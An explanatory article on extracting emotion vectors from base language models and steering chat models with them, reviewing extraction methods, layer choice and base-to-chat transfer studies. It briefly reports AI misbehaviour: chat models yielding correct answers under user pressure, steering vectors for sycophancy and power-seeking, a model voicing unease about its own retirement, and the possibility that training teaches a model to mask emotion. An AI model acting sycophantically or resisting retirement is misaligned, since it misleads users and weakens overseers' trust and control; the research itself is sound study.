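# Steering chat models with emotion vectors taken from base models

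## What the experiment asks

Base-to-chat emotion steering is an experiment to find out whether training a language model to be an assistant, such as Claude, makes its output less emotional, and if so, how. A researcher takes a model that has not yet been trained as an assistant and finds the pattern of internal activity that represents an emotion, such as sadness. The researcher then adds that pattern to the internal activity of the finished assistant while it writes. The assistant may write sadly, say that it has no feelings, produce nonsense, or write as it normally would.

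### Base models, chat models and steering

Developers make an assistant in two stages. First, they train a base model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of mostly human writing. The base model has no role, and if someone gives it half a letter of complaint, it will write the other half. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, explains why this stage should produce some grasp of emotion. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents frustration will predict the letter better. In the second stage, post-training, developers use instruction tuning (practice on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning (rewards for good behaviour) to turn the base model into a chat model, which answers as one character, the assistant.

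The two models work alike internally. They cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model uses the final state of this list to compute how likely each possible next token is. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers, and each token's list holds 4,608 numbers.

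A list of 4,608 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions, and a direction in that space specifies how much to raise or lower each number relative to the others. Many concepts seem to have their own direction. The further the residual stream lies along it, the more strongly the concept figures in what the model is processing. An emotion vector is a direction that represents one emotion concept, and researchers find it by averaging activations, the numbers in the residual stream, over emotional text. The "sad" vector that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Sonnet 4.5 raises the likelihood of tokens such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

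Steering means adding such a vector to the residual stream while the model works. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) gives the operation as a formula, which in its positive form amounts to

$$h' = h + \eta\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where *h* is the residual stream at one token, *v* is the vector and the double bars stand for length. Dividing *v* by its own length leaves only its direction. The steering strength η then sets the length of the added piece as a fraction of the length of the residual stream, so a strength of 0.05 adds a piece one-twentieth as long as the stream itself. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the same formula steers away from the emotion.

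Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 "How does he feel?", without having mentioned any man, and started its answer with "He feels". Without steering, the model continued with "frustrated and defeated" and described a slumped posture. With the "happy" vector added at strength 0.5, it continued with "absolutely elated and joyful!", and with the "sad" vector, "very small and alone". These vectors were chat-derived, meaning that the researchers computed them from the activations of the same chat model they steered. Base-to-chat steering uses the same method but takes the vectors from the base model.

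### Three accounts of what post-training did

Here, "suppression" means only that a chat model sounds less emotional than the base model it came from, whatever happened to the representation of emotion inside it. Suppression could have come about in at least three different ways.

The simplest possibility is erasure, in which post-training changed the model so much that the old direction for sadness no longer represents anything and the later layers do nothing in particular with it. A base-derived vector (one computed from the base model's activations) would then act like noise. Steering with it would leave the text unchanged until the strength was high enough to damage it, and no emotion would appear while the text was still coherent.

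The strong form of this account is already hard to believe. To get emotional text, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, more than 205,000 in all. They read samples for thirty of the emotions and found that the stories conveyed the intended feeling. A chat model that can do this has kept its emotion concepts and can still express them in writing, at least for fictional characters.

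Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) computed vectors for the same 171 emotions separately in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, at three sizes. Hollowell then compared how the emotions lie relative to one another. The pattern of similarities between emotions agreed at above 0.99 in every planned comparison, where 1 is perfect agreement. But Hollowell measured the models as they read stories and did not steer them, so a narrower erasure could still have happened, affecting only what the assistant writes in its own voice.

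On the blocking account, post-training leaves the representation in place but stops it from affecting the output. There is a precedent outside emotion. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Lee and colleagues on a model trained against toxic language. The vectors that promote toxic words were still in the model, but the training had added offsets, spread through the network, that bypassed them. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of its Sonnet 4.5 study, similarly warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the representation in place and teach the model to mask it, though no experiment in the study tests this.

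If the obstacle is an offset of limited size, a strong enough vector should overcome it. If it is a learned habit of writing disclaimers (statements that the model has no feelings, or cannot know whether it has any), the model may keep writing them even with the vector added. So the blocking account predicts an emotional effect that either appears only at high strength or comes mixed with disclaimers.

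Sonnet 4.5 behaves in a way consistent with a block on first-person claims of feeling. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed the opening words from "He feels" to "I feel", the same vectors had less effect on the text, and the model was more likely to express doubt about whether it feels at all. Under the "angry" vector, it wrote that it was "functioning properly right now". This is only weak evidence of a block, because the vectors came from the chat model and the unsteered answer already contained the same kind of doubt.

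The character account holds that post-training changed only which emotions the assistant shows, and did not remove or block the model's ability to produce others. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel that the model is writing, and Anthropic compares the model to a method actor. An actor cast as a butler can still weep, even if the part doesn't call for it. On this view, a base-derived vector should have a normal effect at ordinary strength, because the researcher is supplying an emotion the part doesn't call for and every later step still works.

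Post-training raised gloomy and reflective activations in Sonnet 4.5 and lowered enthusiastic ones. It did not reduce emotion across the board, which somewhat supports this account. The outputs can shift the same way. Asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly retiring it, the base model answered that it had no "personal desires or fears" about its existence. The chat model answered that, if it has anything like continuous experience, there is "something unsettling about obsolescence". One pair of answers is weak evidence, but it does show that a disclaimer need not come from post-training. The base model apparently learned from its training text how an AI assistant is supposed to talk.

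"Ordinary strength" therefore has to be measured against something, and the base model is the natural choice. The researcher first adds the vector to the base model it came from and notes the strength at which the text turns sad and how sad it gets, then repeats this with the chat model, using the same prompts. Without the first step, a weak effect in the chat model could just mean that the vector is weak.

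Even with the yardstick, the predictions do not cleanly separate the accounts. Steering adds to the residual stream what earlier layers would otherwise have written there, so it tests only how later layers use it. If post-training had removed whatever makes the assistant represent sadness in response to bad news but left the later layers alone, the added vector would still work. The result would appear to support the character account, even though the assistant never reached that state on its own. Detecting this requires measuring how active the emotion representation is without steering.

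No outcome of the experiment can show whether the model feels anything. A researcher can measure only a pattern in the residual stream and a piece of text. The "sad" vector produced the phrase "very small and alone" for a fictional man, and the same vectors apply to the user, the assistant and any character in a story. If a steered chat model wrote "I am sad", that would show that the representation can influence first-person claims. Neither that claim nor a disclaimer would show whether the model has feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues also leave the question of subjective experience open, and use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that representations of emotion concepts produce.

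### Why the vector comes from the base model

The experiment takes the vector from the base model because a vector computed from the chat model, though easier to use because it needs no transfer, may already carry the changes that the experiment is looking for. The chat-derived vector is an average over the chat model's activations, so if post-training tied sadness to a reserved, hedging manner, some of that manner may end up in the vector. If post-training discarded the old representation and built a new one, the chat-derived vector would point along the new one and steer well, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that nothing had been lost.

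Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, chose the base version of Gemma 2 27B largely because a base model has no assistant turn, so vectors taken from it cannot be by-products of training an assistant. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model, wrote the stories Hollowell used. The vectors therefore capture how a base model represents emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction, and the stories carry some influence from Claude's post-training.

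Taking the vectors from the base model also has a drawback. A vector can fail in the chat model even if that model still represents the emotion, because it may do so along a different direction. In the closest existing analogue of the experiment, Du and colleagues saw vectors both work and fail when they took vectors for truthfulness and refusal from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B and added them to chat models built on it.

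Adding the truthfulness vector flips a model's judgment of whether a simple statement is true, such as one about which country a city is in. Du and colleagues scored the flip as a share of the largest shift possible. In Meta's own chat model, the vector from the base model scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on six sets of statements, always within 0.04 of the vector from the chat model. The base model's truthfulness direction was therefore still usable after post-training.

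The base-derived refusal vector, by contrast, had little effect on the same chat model. The model refused none of the harmless test requests without steering, 8 percent with the base-derived vector, and all of them with its own refusal vector. Post-training had changed the direction for refusal rather than erased it, since the Chat model still refuses harmful requests almost without fail. The base-derived vector worked much better in another chat model, made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone, where it raised refusals to 85 percent.

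If a base-derived vector fails to produce an emotion in the chat model, chat training may have erased the emotion's representation or moved it. To distinguish between these, the researcher also has to test a chat-derived vector for the same emotion. If the chat-derived vector works where the base-derived one fails, the representation has moved. If neither works at any strength that keeps the output coherent, erasure becomes a serious possibility. Hollowell's figures for Gemma 2 give some reason to expect emotions to behave more like truthfulness than like refusal, but they are not decisive, because a whole set of vectors can rotate together without changing how the vectors are arranged relative to one another.

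### What exists in print

No published study appears to have run the complete experiment with emotion vectors, so the evidence comes from studies of its parts. Sofroniew and colleagues steered a chat model with chat-derived vectors. They also did the reverse transfer, applying those vectors to the underlying base model on the assumption that the directions had kept their meaning. Du and colleagues transferred vectors from base to chat, but for truthfulness and refusal. Hollowell extracted emotion vectors from a base model but did no steering. Hollowell's proposed experiments for others included a comparison with the instruction-tuned version of the same model and a test of whether the vectors can steer the base model. Hollowell carried out the comparison a month later, with the geometric results above. Steering the instruction-tuned version with the same vectors would be a further step beyond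 the proposed steering test.

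## Extracting an emotion vector from a base model

A poorly made vector can fail in the chat model for reasons unrelated to post-training, so the experiment depends heavily on the extraction. Sofroniew and colleagues developed the standard procedure on a chat model, and Hollowell then applied it to a base model with almost no changes.

### From stories to a vector

The procedure starts with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and short stories that Sonnet 4.5 wrote for each. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about a sad character had to convey sadness through what the character did, said, thought and physically felt. If the stories used the word "sad", the vector might mostly represent that word. The stories for every emotion also covered the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, so that the sadness vector would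 not also represent funerals.

The researcher then runs the stories through the model under study and, at a chosen layer, records the residual stream at every token from the 50th on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging these vectors over each story, and then over all the stories for one emotion, gives a single vector for that emotion. Most of the average for sadness has nothing to do with sadness, because it also reflects the model's processing of English, narrative prose and a character in a scene. The averages for the other emotions share this content, so subtracting the mean over all 171 emotions removes most of it.

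Some differences unrelated to emotion remain after the subtraction. To reduce them, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of its activations, the directions in which they vary most. They took enough components to account for half the variance and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them.

In symbols, let $h_{s,t}$ be the residual stream at token *t* of story *s*, $T_s$ the length of that story in tokens, and $N$ the number of stories for emotion *e*. The three steps are

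$$\bar a_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{T_s-49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_s} h_{s,t}$$

$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar a_{e'}$$

$$v_e^{\text{clean}} = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

where $p_1$ to $p_K$ are the principal components of the neutral text, each of length 1.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and the list only three emotions, with averages of (11, 3) for sad, (10, −2) for happy and (9, 2) for angry. Subtracting the mean of the three, (10, 1), gives (1, 2) for sad, (0, −3) for happy and (−1, 1) for angry. If neutral text varies mainly in the first number, its main component is *p* = (1, 0). The dot product of the sad vector with *p* is 1, so cleaning subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (0, 2). The dot product of the happy vector with *p* is 0, so cleaning doesn't change it.

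Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In this example, the sad and happy vectors start with a cosine similarity of 0.89, so they look almost interchangeable. Subtracting the mean changes their cosine similarity to −0.89.

Cleaning matters less than subtracting the mean, and Sofroniew and colleagues got the same qualitative results without cleaning. In this experiment, cleaning could also remove part of the vector for emotions that overlap with an assistant's usual manner, such as calm or patience, because the neutral texts are dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. Comparing the effects of steering with the raw and cleaned vectors would show whether this happens.

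### The vectors from Gemma 2 27B

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so for *Gemma Emotion Vectors* Hollowell had Sonnet 4.5 write a new set to the same design. Hollowell checked 300 of them by hand, judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion, and found the forbidden word in none. Hollowell then ran the stories through the base version of Gemma 2 27B as plain text, computed vectors at all 46 layers, and used layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through, for the main analysis. Both the raw and the cleaned vectors are available for download, so a steering experiment can use them without repeating the extraction.

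The vectors match human judgments of emotion fairly well. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how energetic or agitated they are). The direction along which the 171 vectors vary most correlates with human valence ratings at 0.72, and the next one correlates with arousal ratings at 0.67. Near-synonyms have similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared".

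Much of this structure is already present in the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model looks up before its first layer runs. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. Hollowell built a second set of 171 vectors by averaging the embeddings over the same stories. These null vectors can reflect only which words the stories contain. Even so, their main direction correlated with valence at 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18, so most of the arousal structure must come from the layers.

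Plain word counts support the same conclusion. In the later study of several model sizes, Hollowell split the 100 topics in half and tried to match each emotion in one half to the same emotion in the other. Word counts alone identified the correct emotion out of 171 about 88 percent of the time. Sad stories, for example, evidently share a vocabulary even when they can't use the word "sad".

A vector can therefore have a convincing geometry and still mostly reflect typical words. Steering with such a vector might add mournful vocabulary to the chat model's text without engaging whatever the model uses to represent sadness. The null vectors can serve as a control because they also have 4,608 coordinates and a researcher can add them at the same strength. If a null vector made the text as sad as the layer-31 vector did, the extraction would have captured little beyond vocabulary.

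The vocabulary also comes from Claude, which wrote the stories. They are all in English, and the prompt encouraged descriptions of gesture and bodily sensation, so people writing in real grief or anger may sound quite different. Hollowell proposes repeating the extraction with stories by another model or by people. Until someone does, a chat model's weak response to a sadness vector, for example, could partly reflect a difference in how Claude and Gemma represent sadness.

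### Writing and reading

A base model often cannot write its own stories, as Sonnet 4.5 could, because it only continues text. Given "write a sad story", it may continue with another writing exercise. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, points out that extraction from the model's own writing then fails even if the model represents sadness well. The base model can instead read text from another source, as Gemma did.

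Jeong compared the two methods on 20 emotions. In the writing condition, the model produced ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the activations at the midpoint of each. In the reading condition, the model processed three prepared passages per emotion, and Jeong took the activations at the last token. Both methods used the middle layer and subtracted the average for neutral text. The score is the mean cosine between all pairs of emotion vectors, so a lower score means the vectors are further apart.

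| Model | Chat, writing | Base, writing | Chat, reading | Base, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.441 | 0.633 | 0.596 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.493 | 0.531 | 0.606 | 0.630 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.601 | 0.597 |

Writing separated the emotions better than reading in every comparison. Its advantage was much smaller in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B (0.035) than in the chat version (0.155), but nearly the same in both versions of Mistral 7B. Jeong recommends using the writing method with chat models and the reading method with base models.

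The recommendation is sensible, but these figures support it only loosely. The two methods also differ in the number of texts and in the token used. Jeong describes the writing method as one for chat models only, but reports results from it for three base models without explaining how they were made to write the stories. A low score also does not guarantee a good vector. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have cosines near 0, so a base model whose stories kept drifting off the subject could score well even if its vectors were mostly noise.

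A better reason to have the models read stories rather than write them is that the base model and the chat model can then process exactly the same text. If each model wrote its own stories, a difference between their vectors could come from the stories. Hollowell gives this as the reason for using stories by the same author, whichever model reads them.

Jeong's scores are also not comparable with results from the procedure of Sofroniew and colleagues, because Jeong subtracts neutral text rather than the mean over emotions. Opposite emotions did not have a negative cosine in any of Jeong's models. Happy and sad had a cosine of 0.32 in SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open chat model. Jeong suspects that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence, but the subtraction could explain part of the result. In the two-number example, suppose that neutral text averages (7, 0). Subtracting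 that gives (4, 3) for sad and (3, −2) for happy. Their cosine is 0.33, whereas the same activations gave −0.89 before. Subtracting neutral text leaves whatever emotional stories have in common in every vector, so steering with "sad" would also push the text towards emotional storytelling in general.

### Anisotropy

The component that all of a model's activations share can be very large, which makes them point in nearly the same direction whatever the text. This tendency is called anisotropy. Jeong measured it using the mean cosine similarity between activations for 20 neutral factual sentences, where 1 would mean they all point in the same direction. The mean was 0.686 in the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, 0.808 in SmolLM2 and 0.988 in Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google.

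A cosine similarity of 0.6 between two emotion vectors therefore means little without a baseline from unrelated text. The cosines between emotion vectors were lower than those between neutral sentences, by 0.245 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.451 in SmolLM2. Jeong takes these gaps as evidence of emotional structure, but they may be partly an artefact if the neutral sentences kept the shared component that Jeong had subtracted from the emotion vectors. For a fairer baseline, the researcher could sort neutral passages at random into 20 groups, use the whole extraction procedure to compute a vector for each group, and measure the cosines between those vectors.

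### Choosing the layer and the stories

Jeong bases the choice of the middle layer on measurements at four of the 24 layers in one chat model, SmolLM2. The mean cosine similarity between emotion vectors was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24. Jeong's explanation for this U shape is that early layers deal mostly with individual tokens and the last ones with choosing the next token. Jeong also calls the curve independent of architecture, but four points from one model are weak evidence for that.

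This may not hold for larger models. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the arrangement of the emotions changes sharply between layers 22 and 26 and then stays nearly constant up to layer 40. The words that the vectors promote change too. When Hollowell ranked all 256,000 tokens by how strongly a vector promotes them, the emotion's own word typically ranked about 23,700th at layer 22 and about 5,400th at layer 23. Layer 31 is well inside the stable range, but the middle layer, 23, is where the arrangement is still changing.

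No fixed fraction of depth is safe for every model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tracked valence through the layers of two chat models. In Apertus 8B, which has 32 layers, the main direction among the emotion vectors barely correlated with valence in the first half of the network, and the correlation passed 0.6 only around layer 20. In Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers, this correlation reached 0.83 at layer 16 and dropped to 0.14 one layer later. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma is layer 28, where the correlation was about 0.1 at best. The overall arrangement of the emotions stayed fairly stable through the drop, so the information about valence had probably moved to a less prominent direction.

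Running the base model on the stories once gives activations at every layer, so a researcher can compute a vector for each layer and test them all before choosing one. To keep the test fair, the researcher should choose before steering the chat model.

The choice of stories also affects the vector. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemma and Apertus each write nine stories per emotion and then read both sets. Peak correlations for valence were between 0.72 and 0.83 in every combination. For arousal, the correlation reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but never rose above 0.21 with Apertus's, whichever model was reading. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and bodily cues, but they did not check. If they are right, stories that vary little in these ways could produce a "furious" vector that barely differs from "annoyed". A chat model steered with that vector would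 then seem more subdued than its training had made it.

### Checks before steering

The quickest check is to multiply the vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its residual stream into token scores, and see which tokens score highest. Hollowell's "sad" vector promotes "loneliness", "depression" and "sadness". The "guilty" vector promotes "guilt", followed by unrelated fragments. In the later study, Hollowell had a Claude model grade twelve vectors. A vector passed if at least two of its top five tokens were emotional. In the 27B base model, ten passed, and "guilty" and "calm" failed.

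A researcher can also look for the passages of ordinary text that activate a vector most. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents and found that the top passages generally fit the emotion, but the single token with the strongest activation often did not. For 53 percent of the emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Some high-ranking passages were unrelated to the emotion, such as a patent for a combustion engine that ranked high for both "desperate" and "surprised".

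Neither check rules out a vector that merely tracks vocabulary. Testing for that requires changing the emotional meaning while keeping the wording almost constant. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the number of milligrams in a message to Sonnet 4.5 about taking a painkiller, and the emotion vectors' activations shifted with the dose.

The base model has so far done less well on implied emotion. Hollowell gave Gemma 2 27B the twelve scenarios that Sofroniew and colleagues had written to suggest an emotion without naming it, such as the death of a dog or a break-in. The right vector did not have the highest activation in any of them. Each vector had its own baseline level, and after Hollowell subtracted it, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all twelve cases. But Hollowell chose this correction after seeing the failure, and so treats the result only as a clue. It would be worth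 repeating the test with the scoring rule fixed in advance before anyone relies on these vectors.

The last thing to examine is how well the individual examples behind a vector agree, because an average can conceal disagreement. For an emotion vector, each topic can supply one example: the activations on the sad stories about that topic, minus the mean for all emotions on the same topic. Calling these differences $d_1$ to $d_n$ and their average $v$, the agreement is

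$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, v)$$

If two examples both give the difference (1, 2), their average is (1, 2) and their agreement is 1. The differences (4, 1) and (−2, 3) have the same average, but their agreement is only 0.57, and the average describes neither of them well.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether this figure predicts how well a vector steers. Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and both computed the vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat and added them to it. Steering was more reliable where the differences agreed more closely and where examples with and without the behaviour lay further apart along the vector. These results don't establish a minimum level of agreement for a base-derived emotion vector, because none of the sets concerned emotion and the model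 was a chat model, but they are a reason to start with the emotions whose examples agree best.

Braun also found that phrasing the training prompts differently produced vectors that pointed in distinctly different directions but steered about equally well. Two vectors for "sad" can therefore differ in direction and both be useful, so choosing between them requires testing each on the base model rather than comparing their directions. Jeong steered five base models, the largest of them Llama 3.2 3B, and the vectors shifted the output of each. Gemma 2 27B is much larger, so steering it still needs to be tested separately.

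## Testing whether the vector keeps its meaning in the chat model

A good sadness vector from a base model may not represent sadness in the chat model. The two models could be alike in three separate ways: they may arrange emotions similarly, with sad close to gloomy and far from happy; they may use the same direction for sadness; and adding the base model's vector may make both of them write sadly. The experiment depends on the vector having the same effect in both models, but most published evidence about emotions in base and chat models concerns their arrangement, which can match perfectly even if the direction has changed.

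### A rotated set of vectors

Take a residual stream with only two numbers again, and suppose that post-training turned every emotion vector a quarter-turn anticlockwise.

| Emotion | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| sad | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| gloomy | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| angry | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the base model, the cosine similarity is 0.8 between sad and gloomy, 0 between sad and angry, and −0.6 between gloomy and angry. These similarities are the same in the chat model, so comparing them would show perfect agreement between the two models. But the base model's sad vector, (1, 0), is the chat model's angry vector. A researcher who added it to the chat model would get angry text and might wrongly conclude that post-training had replaced sadness with anger.

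A rotation *R* in any number of dimensions satisfies $(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u\cdot v$ for every pair of vectors, so we cannot detect a rotation between two models from the similarities within each one.

Post-training is unlikely to rotate the whole space, because it adjusts the base model's weights, so the chat model inherits the base model's coordinates. A change in some directions is much more plausible. This seems to have happened with the refusal vector that Du and colleagues took from Llama 3.1 8B, which barely worked in Meta's chat model.

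### Arrangement

Results from other model families support Hollowell's finding of agreement above 0.99 for Gemma 2. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared the base and chat versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave each model the same short passages for 20 emotions and a neutral category, subtracted the mean over all 21 categories from the last-token activations, and used the layer where the resulting vectors were furthest apart. Jeong then ranked the 210 pairs of vectors by similarity in each model and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

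| Model | Base and chat correlation |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.190 |

The first five figures are high, but models from different families also correlate well. The chat versions of those five models correlated with one another at 0.83 on average. Llama 3.2 3B's chat model correlated with its own base model at 0.918 and with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B at 0.919. The two Llama chat models have residual streams of 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions, so a vector from one cannot be added to the other. Two models can therefore correlate at 0.92 without sharing any direction.

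Models with similar emotion arrangements can also behave very differently. In Jeong's tests, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user in eight of ten scenarios, while the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B did so in two, even though their emotion arrangements correlated at 0.81. This is only one pair of models, and the behaviour was not emotional, but it is a reason not to infer what a chat model will write from its emotion arrangement.

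The low figure for Gemma 3 1B probably reflects a failed measurement. Its base version has extreme anisotropy (0.997), and its arrangement of emotions correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those of the other models in the study. The calculations also became numerically unstable from about layer 12. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganises emotions only in models where they are poorly organised, but presents this as a hypothesis because it rests on one model. Either way, a base model like this would be a poor choice for the experiment because its vectors are unreliable.

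An emotion can also remain detectable while the way the model represents it changes. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) used 96 short scenes that a clinical psychologist wrote to convey eight emotions without any emotion words, such as a table set for two beside an urn. For each model, Keeman trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the emotion from the activations. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a text with the emotion above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, the probes scored 0.988 on the base model and 0.981 on the chat model. The gap was smaller in Gemma 2 9B and largest, at about 0.02, in Llama 3.2 1B.

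Post-training therefore left the information almost intact. But Keeman trained a new probe for each model, and a new probe can find an emotion wherever the model represents it. The scores don't show whether a probe from the base model would have worked in the chat model.

Keeman also examined whether the activations group texts by emotion or by wording, using a second set of texts that did contain emotion words. The base version of Llama 3 8B grouped them more by wording, and the chat version more by emotion. Gemma 2 9B changed in the opposite direction. All the scores were low, between 0.04 and 0.13 on a scale up to 1. Keeman treats this part as exploratory, and none of 48 related tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the result for Gemma is real, a vector from stories without emotion words may fit its chat model less well when the prompts contain them.

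Differences between kinds of text also appear in OLMo 2, another open model. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared artificial sentences, rewritten to express different emotions, with human-written text in several languages. They made this comparison within each model and did not compare base activations with chat activations. In OLMo's chat version, the average direction for each emotion agreed well between the two kinds of text, with a cosine of about 0.9, but the distances between individual texts were badly distorted in about half of the layers.

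The base version of OLMo already had more distortion than the other models, and the chat version did better than the base on a second measure of how well distances carry over. The evidence about the effect of post-training is therefore mixed. The distortion matters less for steering than it may seem, because an emotion vector is itself an average direction. But it means a vector from artificial stories could do badly on human text even without any change between base and chat, so the researcher needs to test the move to human text and the move to the chat model separately.

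### Direction

Researchers have compared base and chat directions mainly for concepts other than emotion. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, a rough write-up of a day's experiment, is an early example. It compares vectors from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B for behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and power-seeking. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors started near 1 in the early layers and then fell. For some behaviours, it rose again to about 0.9 around layer 11.

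The high values in the early layers are not very informative, because those layers deal mostly with individual tokens and both models receive the same tokens. The second peak is more informative. It suggests that post-training can leave a direction nearly intact in the middle layers while changing it elsewhere, which a comparison at only one layer could easily miss.

The more recent figures are less encouraging. Xu (2026, *From Geometry to Behavior*) studied a direction for explaining things by analogy in seven pairs of base and chat models. The direction is the average activation on prompts that ask for an analogy minus the average on prompts that ask for a technical explanation. One column below gives the highest cosine between the base and chat vectors over all combinations of a base layer and a chat layer. The other gives the cosine when both vectors come from the layer where steering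 the chat model worked best.

| Model | Highest cosine, any two layers | Cosine at the chat model's best steering layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Xu concludes from the highest values that post-training preserved the direction in Qwen and reorganised it in Gemma. The other column matters more for a steering experiment, because the researcher has to add the vector at a particular layer. Qwen does no better than Gemma in that column. The highest value is also the best of thousands of combinations in the larger models, and it may come from layers where steering has little effect.

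All these cosines are well above chance. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in either direction. But a cosine of 0.3 still means that most of the base-derived vector points somewhere else. If *b* and *c* are the base-derived and chat-derived vectors, each scaled to length 1, and *k* is their cosine, then

$$b = k\,c + \sqrt{1-k^2}\;u$$

where *u* has length 1 and is at right angles to *c*. With *k* = 0.3, the part along the chat model's own direction has length 0.3 and the rest has length 0.95. To push the chat model as far along *c* as the chat-derived vector would, the researcher has to use 3.3 times the strength. The sideways push is then 3.2 times as long as the useful one would have been on its own, and may damage the text.

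This makes a partly changed direction hard to distinguish from a block. In both cases, the base-derived vector might produce emotion only at high strength, or the text might become incoherent before any emotion appears. A researcher who measured only the required strength would probably mistake a changed direction for a block. For Gemma 2 27B, the source of Hollowell's vectors, Xu's figure of 0.55 would mean that 1.8 times the strength is needed. But that figure is for analogies, and the one for emotions is still missing.

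### Effect

After comparing vectors from the two models, researchers studying Llama 2 computed vectors for sycophancy, refusal and other behaviours from the base model's activations, added them to the chat model and measured its answers to multiple-choice questions. The vectors kept much of their effect, especially between layers 10 and 15, roughly where the two models' vectors became similar again after diverging in earlier layers.

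There are also results for vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, did not average activations to get their vectors. They started with vectors of zeros, one for each layer, and used reinforcement learning to adjust them until the model solved more problems. They then moved the vectors to related models and scored the result as

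$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{score with the other model's vectors} - \text{score without vectors}}{\text{score with its own vectors} - \text{score without vectors}}$$

so that 1 means that the borrowed vectors helped as much as the model's own.

| Model | Base to chat | Chat to base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

In all three pairs, vectors transferred better from base to chat than from chat to base. This may be because the chat model keeps most of what the base model can do, while a chat-derived vector may rely on something that only post-training added. The result is encouraging for the experiment, which moves vectors from base to chat.

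Some of this transfer may be superficial, though. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for the last layer alone, it worked largely by making the answer begin with a word such as "To" or "Step". In a Qwen math model, adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's benefit. A vector that promotes a useful word can transfer between models even if they represent reasoning differently. A sadness vector that mostly reflects vocabulary could appear to transfer for the same reason.

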